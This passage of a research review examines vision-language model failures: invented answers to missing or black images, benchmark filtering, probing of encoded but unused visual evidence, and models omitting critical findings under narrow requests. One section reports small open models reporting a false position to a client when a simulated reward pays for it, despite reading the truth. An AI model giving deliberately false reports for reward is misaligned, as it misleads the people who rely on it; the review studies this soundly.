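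Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This may catch too few of them. When Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 that instruction, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they asked the same questions as if an image were present. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects. They infer that the model works in two different ways and uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as though it had an image. A simpler possible explanation is that the guessing prompt, which also asked for a reason, made the model more cautious. Either way, a model that fails a question when told to guess may still answer it correctly from the text alone when asked as if an image were present.

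The researchers' remedy is B-Clean, a procedure for filtering an existing benchmark. They run every model under comparison without images, delete each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and then test all the models with images on what remains. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as the candidates, it removed about three quarters of the questions:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
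|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Many of the deleted questions were probably sound. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions by luck. On every remaining question, all three models gave a wrong answer or none from the text alone. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the filter selects questions with misleading wording. B-Clean is a useful test of whether models can use an image to correct a wrong expectation, but it underestimates how well they read images in general.

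GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. The margins were about five and ten questions, so the swaps could easily be due to chance.

### Does a high score without images mean the model ignores them?

Accuracy without the image measures how well a model can answer from the text alone. It doesn't show whether the model uses the image when one is supplied, because text and image often point to the same answer. If a question about a traffic light mentions flowing traffic, a model that answers "green" may or may not have used the image. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

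Their data show that the models do use the images. Adding images raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM by 22 percentage points, so the images changed its answers to at least a fifth of the questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy with and without images in ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. Adding the images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points, depending on the domain.

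A better test changes the image and checks whether the answer changes with it. The earlier tests with recolored bananas and stop signs did this, and the models usually reported the altered color. A high score without images still exposes a weakness in the benchmark, because a correct answer to a question that can be answered without the image is weak evidence that the model saw anything.

### Why training permits mirages

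Ahmed and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why models learn this behavior. Suppose one model makes the best possible use of images and another makes the best possible predictions from the question alone. The difference between their training losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

Here $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ given the question $Q$, and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the image $V$ is also known. Their difference, $I(A; V \mid Q)$, is the information the image adds. If the wording of a yes-or-no question makes "yes" 90% likely, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and an image can't add more than that. If the wording leaves both answers equally likely, an image can add up to a full bit. A model therefore gains little from using the image when questions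 are predictable, although it still gains something whenever the difference is positive.

The second part of the account concerns the missing image itself. Ordinary training data always include the picture, so the loss places no constraint on what the model does without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that the question makes likely:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv,$$

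where $\varnothing$ stands for the absent image and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how likely the model takes image $v$ to be, given question $q$. People tend to photograph moles that worry them, and such pictures are the ones that end up in datasets. A model that imagines a typical photograph of a mole would therefore imagine a suspicious one. This fits Gemini 3 Pro's bias toward disease, but the averaging is an assumption that nobody has observed inside a model.

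If the account is right, training on examples of missing images should help models recognize when an image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models on questions paired with four kinds of image: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from a different domain. The target response for the last three was to decline. Across 15 training runs, the mirage rate on black and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training models to refuse in general did not have this effect.

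Mirages on black images disappeared. Those that remained were mostly on wrong images from the same domain, such as a chest X-ray from a different patient than the one in the question. People also find these cases hard. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 for black images. The training also made models decline some questions that they should have answered. In four runs with the same model and settings, the rate of wrongly declining a valid image ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

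The choice of target response seems to matter. Hong and Quan tried to reduce invented answers by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its response to the real image over its response to a black one. After training, the model invented content for 99.7% of black images, up from 45.8%. They think it memorized the preferred text without learning to use the image.

### What models do with a black image

A black image differs slightly from a missing one because the model still receives something, which it could truthfully describe as black. Researchers can therefore ask whether the model detected that the real image was absent. Hong and Quan gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, first with the real image and then with a black one of the same size, and sorted the 9,000 results in three steps.

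They first checked whether the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable. If the probability per word fragment rose by less than a factor of about 4.5, they recorded perceptual blindness. They then measured how far the black image shifted the model's probabilities for its next words. A small shift counted as a language shortcut, meaning that the model would have said much the same without the picture. In the remaining cases, they called the response robust refusal if the model declined to answer or pointed out that the image was black, and visual sycophancy if it answered anyway. Here, "sycophancy" does not imply pressure from a user.

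Robust refusal accounted for 47.8% of the results, visual sycophancy for 28.1%, language shortcuts for 18.6% and perceptual blindness for 5.6%. Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9%. Hong and Quan withdrew that figure after finding that their test had classified 4,299 explicit refusals as sycophancy. The corrected figure still depends on the cut-off between a small and a large shift, and other reasonable cut-offs give values from about 15 to 36%.

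The differences between models are more informative than the average. The table includes one model, Llama-3.2-90B, that they tested in addition to the nine.

| Model | Invented content | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
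| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 76.4% | 48.0% | 16.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 71.8% | 8.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 31.9% | 0.1% |

The newer Qwen generation almost stopped inventing content, while its accuracy on real images rose by only about 3 points. Hong and Quan suspect changes in the later stages of training, but they can't separate these from other differences between the generations. GPT-5.2 invented content more often than GPT-5.1, so a newer model isn't reliably better at this.

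They also conclude that larger models of the same generation fabricate more. That holds for Llama, but for Qwen2.5-VL it depends on the measure. The larger Qwen model showed more visual sycophancy but invented content for slightly fewer black images overall. Most of the change came from language shortcuts, which fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

"Perceptual blindness" is also a doubtful name. Molmo2-4B accounts for 86% of the cases given this label, yet probes could detect the missing image in its internal states, as they could in those of the other models. This information had little effect on what the model was likely to say. Two readers who examined responses from all the models found no sign of a problem with the image in 20 of 25 cases of visual sycophancy.

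### Two possible sources of a mirage

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that something like a mirage can also happen while the image is present. They studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They labeled a response to a real image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model replied without the image that it couldn't answer. To stop the probe from relying on the topic, they reworded each question four times and paired versions of the same question that had received different labels.

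Probes could partly predict the label from the model's internal states. On radiology questions from the VQA-RAD benchmark, they were 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier that saw only the response text reached 62% and 59%. On the other benchmarks, the probes' advantage over the text classifier was sometimes only 1 to 3 points, too little to mean much with test sets of at most 100 examples. A different probe, which used the change in internal states between the runs with and without the image, reached 96 to 97% on VQA-RAD, but this is less impressive than it looks because the labels also came from comparing those two runs.

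Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two sources, which they call textual bias and spurious images. With textual bias, the model answers from the wording and doesn't engage with visual information. With a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. Removing clues from benchmark questions could prevent the first kind but wouldn't prevent the second.

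Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. They measured how much the question text helps a model toward the correct answer $a^*$ with a Prior Harnessing Index,

$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing),$$

where $Q_\varnothing$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which means that the text made the correct answer roughly three times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less likely. Yet VQA-RAD also produced many mirage-like responses, and 98% of them were to questions that another model judged impossible to answer without the image. If the wording doesn't supply the answer, Ben-Levi and colleagues reason, an imagined picture might.

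This hypothesis is plausible but has little support. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, including subject and answer format. Training separate probes on questions that seem to need an image and questions that don't should have helped to separate the two sources, but accuracy stayed at about 60%. A more basic problem is that the labels can be wrong. A model that correctly reads a normal chest X-ray, but would also have guessed "normal" without it, is labeled "mirage-like" even though it used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their two sources as a hypothesis and say that testing it will require altering the internal states and observing whether the answers change.

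## Information the model encodes but does not report

When a model gives a wrong answer about an image it received, its internal states may have lacked the evidence for the right answer (a representation failure), or they may have contained evidence that the model didn't use (a utilization failure). Researchers examine these states to tell which failure occurred.

### How researchers examine internal states

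At every layer, a model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each position in its input, including each visual token and each piece of the question. Researchers study these vectors in three main ways.

**Probes.** To train a probe, researchers collect the model's hidden states for many images with known answers. A linear probe predicts the answer from a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries. If it beats chance on new images, the states contain information about the answer. Because each state has thousands of entries, a probe can also learn accidental patterns, so careful researchers repeat the test with shuffled labels or grayed-out images.

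A vision-language model's last step multiplies a hidden state by a matrix that gives every vocabulary entry a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. If "red" outscores "green" at the visual tokens covering a traffic light, that is evidence that those states encode the light as red. A low score for "red" is weaker evidence that they don't, because earlier layers may store the color in a form that this matrix doesn't pick up.

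**Swapping states.** Researchers run the model on two images, such as a yellow banana and the same banana recolored blue. At a chosen layer, they copy hidden states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run and let the computation continue. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the copied states influence the answer. The other two methods show only what the states contain.

### Estimating the share of unused evidence

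Veikherman and colleagues estimate what share of a model's errors are utilization failures. Let $\varphi = 1$ if the hidden states contain enough evidence for the correct answer, and $\varphi = 0$ otherwise. The quantity they want is

$$\mu = P(\varphi = 1 \mid \text{error}).$$

$\varphi$ cannot be observed directly, so the result of a probe, $M$, serves as a proxy. The estimate is the share of wrong answers for which the probe detects evidence of the right answer.

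The probe, VELens, combines the logit lens with a trained classifier. Suppose the question is about the color of a yellow car. At each layer, VELens takes each visual token covering the car and calculates the fraction of other color words that rank below "yellow". It averages these fractions over the car's tokens to get one score per layer, and a logistic regression turns the scores into a yes or no. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car, and the combined result is yes only if both probes give a yes. The best combination of the two scored 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 0.5 is chance. The data were 6,074 ordinary photographs, with questions about 11 colors, 15 materials and 5 shapes.

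A probe can be wrong in both directions, so Veikherman and colleagues also derive bounds. They alter each image in two ways that leave the right answer unchanged. Adding noise to the object weakens the evidence, and blurring its surroundings makes the object stand out. Writing $M_-$ and $M_+$ for the probe's verdicts on the noisy and emphasized images, the theorem is

$$1 - \frac{P(M = 0 \mid \text{error})}{P(M_- = 0 \mid \text{error})} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{P(M = 1 \mid \text{error})}{P(M_+ = 1 \mid \text{error})}.$$

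Suppose the probe finds evidence in 80 of 100 wrong answers and nothing in the other 20, and that it finds nothing in 50 of the noisy images. The theorem assumes that when evidence is missing from the original, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy images, which here means at least half the time. If more than 40 of the errors were representation failures, the probe would have found nothing in more than 20, so at least 60 must be utilization failures. For the upper bound, suppose the probe finds evidence in 90 of the emphasized images. If it finds evidence at least that often whenever the evidence is actually there, utilization failures can't exceed 80/0.9, or about 89.

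On the real data, utilization failures made up an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The upper bounds are less informative because emphasizing the object hardly changed how often the probe found evidence.

The lower bounds depend on the assumption about missing evidence. LLaVA's lower bound would fall below 50% if the probe found no evidence in only 30% of the cases where it was missing. That could happen if the probe relies on association. For example, visual tokens that encode the shape of a fire engine might rank "red" highly even if the encoder had lost the color, and most fire engines in ordinary photographs are red. The noise test wouldn't expose this, because noise also obscures the shape.

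Veikherman and colleagues also tried to make the models use the evidence. At every layer, they increased the weight that the text positions gave to the object's visual tokens by a factor of about seven. This corrected 25.2% of the errors classed as utilization failures, where the probe had found evidence, and 12% of those where it hadn't. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of failure. However, the method also made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong, and it requires knowing where the object is.

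### Pictures that contradict expectation

A blue banana avoids the problem of association, because everything about it except its color suggests yellow. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten open models 493 recolored objects and tracked the scores of two words through the layers, one for the color in the picture and one for the object's usual color. The word for the color in the picture ended with the higher score in 58 to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

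Linear probes could read the color from early layers with almost the same confidence in failures and successes. The recoloring also changed the hidden states by a similar amount in both groups. This measure of encoding strength predicted failures hardly better than chance, with a score of 0.53. Weak encoding therefore doesn't explain most of these errors.

The paper also reports that the gap between the two words' final scores predicts a model's success rate (a correlation of 0.85 across seven models), but encoding strength does not. The first result is close to circular, because the researchers counted an answer as successful when the pictured color had the higher final score.

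One test on nine of the models replaced states in the blue-banana run with those from the yellow-banana run. Replacing the states at every position in one layer changed 60 to 84% of outputs from the pictured color to the usual one. Replacing only the last position changed 0 to 1%. Most of the effect came from the image positions, and replacing the text positions alone did almost nothing.

This experiment shows that the models use the encoded color when they answer correctly, but not that they could have used it when they answered wrongly. If a model already calls the blue banana yellow, inserting states from a yellow banana can't show whether it could have used the encoded blue. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found no swap that moved an answer toward the pictured color, which is expected because the inserted states always came from the ordinary picture.

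In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) swapped states in the other direction. They paired each normal picture with a copy edited to change a count, such as an ostrich given a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

Zhou and colleagues used probes at each layer to predict a count from 1 to 9. When the model wrongly gave the usual count, the probe for at least one intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. They considered only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples. Even so, searching many layers gives the probes several chances to be right by luck.

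They next copied the hidden state at the end of the question from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run. They measured how far this raised the score of the edited count relative to the usual one. The effect was small through the middle layers, more than tripled at layer 27 of 36 (from 0.067 to 0.223), and reached 0.301 at the output. Nearly all the jump came from layer 27's attention step, in which a position gathers information from earlier positions.

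A swap at the output substitutes the edited picture's result, so 0.301 is the full average effect of the edit, which multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by only about 1.35. The third leg did affect the output, but too weakly to change most answers. The late jump is harder to interpret because, after a swap in the middle layers, later attention steps can still draw on the visual tokens of the two-legged bird and overwrite what the researchers inserted. A middle-layer swap with little effect therefore doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the information there.

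### Removing the evidence

Another approach is to blur the relevant part of a picture and see whether the answer changes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested six models this way on three benchmarks, measuring how far the next-word probabilities shifted. The shift was close to zero for 40 to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Different models tended to be insensitive to the blurring on the same questions, which suggests that the cause lies partly in the questions.

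Zhang took 83 questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B's output had barely changed, and trained a probe on the vision encoder of each model tested. The probes distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, but the models' preferred word changed in only 2 to 11% of cases. Zhang reports a gap of more than 65 percentage points between the two figures for every model.

That number exaggerates the problem. A probe that guesses at random scores 50%, whereas a model that ignores the blur has a change rate of zero, so the two figures are on different scales. The probe also detects the blur rather than the answer, and a model can register that a dog is blurry and still correctly answer that the picture contains a dog. When Zhang blurred whole pictures instead of regions, the share of insensitive questions for Qwen3-VL-8B fell from about 42% to 6%.

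Zhou and colleagues blurred whole pictures in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. Across twelve benchmarks, three models kept the same answer at every step for 29 to 48% of questions on average. On RePOPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is present, about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right. Meanwhile, accuracy on all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%.

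Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks give credit to answers that don't depend on visual detail. The result is equally consistent with a model that uses the clear pictures properly but says "no" whenever it can't see. All of that model's original "no" answers would stay the same after blurring, and most would be right because it first gave them when the picture was clear.

### A decodable answer that the model does not use

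*Seen but Unsaid*, by a different Zhang (2026), gives the clearest case of an answer that can be decoded from the model but plays no detectable part in its output. Each question used two images. The first contained four shapes, one of them marked, and the second contained exact copies of all four in new positions, labeled A to D. The model had to name the copy of the marked shape.

Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe reading the hidden state at the position where the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time. After correcting for the model's preferences among the four answer letters, the gap between the probe and the model was 21 points.

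Zhang then edited that hidden state. Removing the component that the probe relied on, or making it two or four times as strong, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, no more than editing random components did. The model's output therefore did not depend on the answer that the probe read from the state. Other edits at the same layer had some effect. Pushing the state toward a letter that the model had not chosen switched about 3 to 4% of answers, compared with at most 0.4% for random pushes.

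However, the same edits also had no effect when Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the same point in two pictures of one scene, a task it mostly got right. The model must have compared the images to do this, presumably in a way the edits didn't affect. An edit without effect shows only that the output doesn't depend on that component at that layer, so the model may still have used the image.

On a third task, Qwen3-VL-8B had to match the same part of two different objects, such as an ear on two cats. It scored 44%, and a probe at the answer position did no better. But a method that directly compared the visual tokens for the relevant parts scored 16 points higher than the probe. The evidence was in the visual tokens but had not reached the answer position. Evidence can therefore go unused in at least two ways. It may not reach the answer position, or it may reach it without the model acting on it.

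### From "decodable" to "perceived"

Several of these papers conclude that the models see correctly and then fail to act on what they see. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A probe can read the fact from the model's internal states for new images.
2. The probe responds to the fact itself and not to something correlated with it.
3. The rest of the model can use the information in the form and place in which it is stored.
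4. The information affects the model's answers, at least under some conditions.
5. The model therefore perceived the fact, and an answer that contradicts it is a failure to use what the model perceived.

The studies support the first premise well. The recolored and edited pictures are good evidence for the second, at least for color and counts. Ordinary photographs are weaker evidence for it, as the fire engine example shows.

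The main objection is to the third premise. A classifier trained on raw pixels could tell whether a traffic light is red, but nobody would conclude from this that a model given the same image has perceived the color. A probe might similarly compute the answer from information that the model cannot process. In Zhang's shape test, for example, comparing the marked regions directly gave almost perfect matches as early as the vision encoder's output, because the copies had identical pixels. Simple probes reduce this risk but can't remove it, since even a weighted sum can pick out a pattern that no later layer responds to.

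State swapping partly addresses the objection, because an answer that changes after a swap must depend on something in the copied states. But the copied states carry every difference between the two images, and the answer may have changed because of a difference other than the fact the probe was trained to read. A swap can also create a combination of states that never occurs in normal use, and the model may respond to it unusually. The swaps described above also do not show whether the model could have used the evidence in the cases where it went wrong.

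Interventions that correct errors provide better evidence. Increasing attention to the object corrected a quarter of the errors in which VELens had found evidence. To improve matching of object parts, Zhang retrained only 0.02% of Qwen3-VL-8B's parameters, those that determine how 32 of its attention heads compare positions. With 2,000 training examples, accuracy rose from 43% to 71%. The visual encoder stayed the same, so much of the necessary evidence must already have been available, although strictly the result shows only that a slightly different model can use it.

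If "perceived" means only that researchers can find the information inside the model, the first two premises are enough. All four are needed to claim that the model could have answered correctly with the information it had. The figures of 84.4% and 70.0% are therefore best read as estimates of how often the evidence was decodable, not of how many errors the model would avoid by using that evidence better.

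### Comparison with radiologists' errors

The nearest counterpart to a utilization failure is Kundel and Nodine's decision error, in which the radiologist looks at a nodule for a long time but does not report it. However, a long look shows that the radiologist spent time on the right place, not what information they got from it, while a probe shows that the model holds the information, not that it used it. A decision error also implies that the radiologist considered the nodule and dismissed it, but a model's evidence may never reach the position where it forms its answer. This happens in the cat-ear task, which counts as a utilization failure but is closer to a recognition error, in which the radiologist looks at a nodule without picking it out from the background. The shape-matching errors are closer to decision errors, although nothing indicates that the model weighed the correct answer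 and rejected it.

The share of decision errors among missed nodules (45%) is not comparable with the 84.4% and 70.0% for the two models, because the 45% depends on a cut-off in looking time and the models' figures depend on a probe's accuracy.

Radiologists also make reasoning errors after reading every finding correctly, and the two-way split has no separate category for these. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards listing items' cost, weight and other properties, and asked for a selection that satisfied several rules at once. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time. With eight cards in a grid, its selection satisfied all the rules only 19.75% of the time. Giving it the same facts as text raised this to 33.5%, so most of the failures would probably have occurred without any image. Dai and colleagues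 also tested smaller models on individual facts while the whole grid was visible. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got every fact right for 362 grids, but made a valid selection for only 5.8% of them. These errors come mainly from difficulty combining facts, so calling them "unused evidence" would wrongly suggest a visual problem.

### Misreporting for a reward

In the errors described so far, the evidence has too little influence on the answer. A report can also be false when the model does use the evidence. In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) tested four small open models with pictures of a red circle above a number line from 0 to 20. Each model had to report the circle's position to a client who couldn't see the picture and would move to whatever number the model gave.

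In one version of the prompt, the model would receive the highest payment if the client ended up at the true position, and in another, if the client ended up exactly three units to one side. The prompt stated that the payments were simulated. Each scene also had a text version that gave the position. The table shows how often each model read the picture correctly when no payment was involved, and how often it gave the false number that paid best.

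| Model | Read the picture correctly | False number, position given as text | False number, position shown in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| InternVL3-2B | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63% | 16% | 5% |

InternVL3 and Gemma misread too many pictures for their lower rates to mean much. The two Qwen models are more informative, because both also reported the true position for all 120 pictures when accuracy paid best. The smaller Qwen model gave the profitable false number less often with pictures than with text, but this is weak evidence of greater honesty, because only 20 of its 33 other reports were truthful and the remaining 13 were false in some other way.

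In another condition, the model had to write down its own reading before its report to the client. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote the correct position for all 120 pictures, then reported the false number for 117 of them. In a separate condition, the prompt added that the client wanted the true position, but the two Qwen models gave the false number for 116 and 120 of the 120 pictures.

This behavior is closer to dishonesty than an ordinary utilization failure is. When a model calls a blue banana yellow, an expectation has overridden the blue it encoded, and the model may give the same answer however plainly someone asks. Here the model answers truthfully under neutral questioning but gives a false answer when the prompt rewards one. It also has to use the true position to be wrong by exactly three units in the required direction. The pattern fits Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie except for intent,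 and Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent.

The models may have treated the payment as an instruction. When the prompt replaced the payment with a plain statement that the client should end up three units away, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the shifted number for every picture. Across five paraphrases of the payment sentence, its false reports with text ranged from 7 to 120 out of 120, which is hard to reconcile with a stable motive to earn the reward. Following an instruction would be less like lying, but the client would still receive a false number from a model that had read the right one.

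## Findings left out because the question was narrow

A report can mislead by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a chest scan shows a small nodule and a collapsed lung. If the report describes only the nodule, each sentence may match what the model encoded from the scan, but a doctor who reads it will probably assume that nothing else is urgent. Tests that check only whether a model's statements are true can't detect this failure.

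### Why radiologists miss a second abnormality

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if the same image contains another one. In the 1960s, researchers called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that finding one abnormality satisfies the radiologist, who then stops looking. Psychologists later found the same effect in students searching for letters and renamed it "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence from both fields.

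The standard radiology experiment uses two copies of an X-ray, one with a simulated nodule added. If radiologists detect the original abnormality less well in that copy, the nodule must be responsible, because the images are otherwise identical.

The original theory, that people miss a second target because they stop searching after finding the first, explains only part of the effect. In an early test, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, and an eye-tracking study found that people rarely stop right after their first find. But people who stop sooner do miss more. Another theory is that finding one target prepares people to see similar ones. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, but they still missed some when the two were identical.

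The best-supported theory is that the first target uses up attention and working memory. People miss fewer second targets if the first one disappears once they have found it, and they miss more if their eyes reach the second target 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. Adamo and colleagues point out that this theory doesn't yet specify a mechanism and that none of the three theories explains all the results.

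The size of the effect also depends on how researchers calculate it. People tend to find the easier target first, so the remaining targets are harder than average. Comparing them with all single targets therefore exaggerates the effect. Four methods applied to the same data gave effects from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations. In some later X-ray studies, radiologists' false alarms fell along with their hits, which suggests that they had become more reluctant to report anything.

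### The gorilla in the chest scan

Satisfaction of search concerns targets that people know to look for. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) missed it, although more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it, according to Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*.

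Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, repeated the gorilla experiment with a disease that radiologists do need to find. They asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules on a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimeters across. When asked afterwards, 66% said they had seen no sign of breast cancer. More experienced radiologists did no better. In a second group of 30, who chose from a list of possible abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass. The list included "a breast mass", so the second group had a hint as well as a broader task.

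### The inattentional gap in models

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow request has a similar effect on models. For model $m$ and test item $i$, let $R = 1$ if the response mentions a critical finding and $R = 0$ if it doesn't. The gap is

$$IG_{m,i} = R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} - R^{\text{task}}_{m,i},$$

where "open" is a request to report everything and "task" is a narrower one. Shin defines a model's overall gap over only those items where the open request produced the finding, so that a finding the model can't report at all doesn't count as suppressed. If a model mentions a collapsed lung in 60 scenarios when asked openly, and in 15 of those 60 when asked about a nodule, its gap is 0.75.

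The first experiment used text only. Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung, to make 64 radiology scenarios. Four models received each scenario with three different requests. The open request asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one for only the nodule.

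In the second experiment, Shin placed a yellow star or a translucent disc on the left or right lung in 12 chest images, making 48 test images. Each object was 4% of the image's width. Shin asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. The table shows how often they mentioned the dangerous finding in the text and the star in the images.

| Model | Text, focused | Text, strict | Star, counting ribs | Star, open |
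|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | 50% | 79% |

With the open request, all four models reported the dangerous finding in the text about 100% of the time.

Shin then tried three larger models on 24 of the text scenarios. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the dangerous finding at most 9% of the time under the two narrow requests, and GPT-5 never did. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it 83 to 96% of the time, in one case calling it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". It still did so 96% of the time when the prompt said that mentioning other findings would count as a failure. Whether a model mentions such a finding seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its size.

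Whether the models mentioned an extra finding also depended on what it was. In 36 driving scenarios, the four original models mentioned a second hazard 58 to 97% of the time when the focused request was to report on the vehicle ahead. These hazards, such as a child entering the road, were more striking than the radiology findings.

Short answers may partly explain the omissions. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, responses averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three questions, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Haiku mentioned the finding 88% of the time. The OpenAI models still never did, so length can't be the only cause.

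### How much the experiments establish

The gap in the text experiment is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Shin worked alone and used two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge the responses. The judges agreed closely, but they read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they would have counted a warning at the end of a long work-up as an omission. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and had the judges read whole responses, the two OpenAI models mentioned the finding 19 to 20% of the time, about twice as often as before. These two models still left out most of the dangerous findings, while completing the requested work-up in about nine cases out of ten.

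The GPT-5 result rests on less data because the model often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing. That left only nine usable comparisons for the focused request. All seven models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Shin's later audit found more basic faults in the image set: two of the 12 images were duplicates of others, one was a labeled anatomical drawing, and one was a photograph of X-ray equipment, on which counting ribs makes little sense. On the eight distinct X-ray images that remained, GPT-4o still mentioned the star 94% of the time when asked an open question and never when asked to count ribs. For Claude Sonnet and the disc, the difference between the two questions shrank to three images out of 16.

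The open request also gave a hint by asking for "anything unexpected or artificial", so some of the objects reported under it may have been guesses. On 11 images with no added object, GPT-4o reported an added object in four cases. The other models did so less often, and none did when asked to count ribs. A plain request to describe the image would have been a fairer comparison.

### Was the model only following instructions?

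Shin argues that instructions cause inattentional blindness in people too. The radiologists missed the gorilla because they had been told to look for nodules, so following instructions is how the effect arises rather than a rival explanation for it. This is Shin's reply to the objection that a model asked about a nodule should write about the nodule.

This reply shows that the failures have similar causes, but not that the failures themselves are similar. The radiologists who missed the gorilla didn't know it was there. A radiologist who saw it and chose not to mention it would not have been blind to it. For this reason, Hults and colleagues require researchers to measure noticing directly, usually by asking people afterwards what they saw, whereas Shin measured only what the models wrote.

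Asking a model afterwards wouldn't show whether it had noticed a finding it left out, because the image is still in its input and it can examine it again. The model's architecture can provide better evidence. If a model receives the image before the question, it has the same visual tokens under both requests. If it then reports the star under one request but not the other, it failed to use or report evidence it had. The models Shin tested are closed, so outsiders can't check whether they work this way. In the text scenarios, the dangerous finding was written in the prompt, so the models didn't have to detect it in an image.

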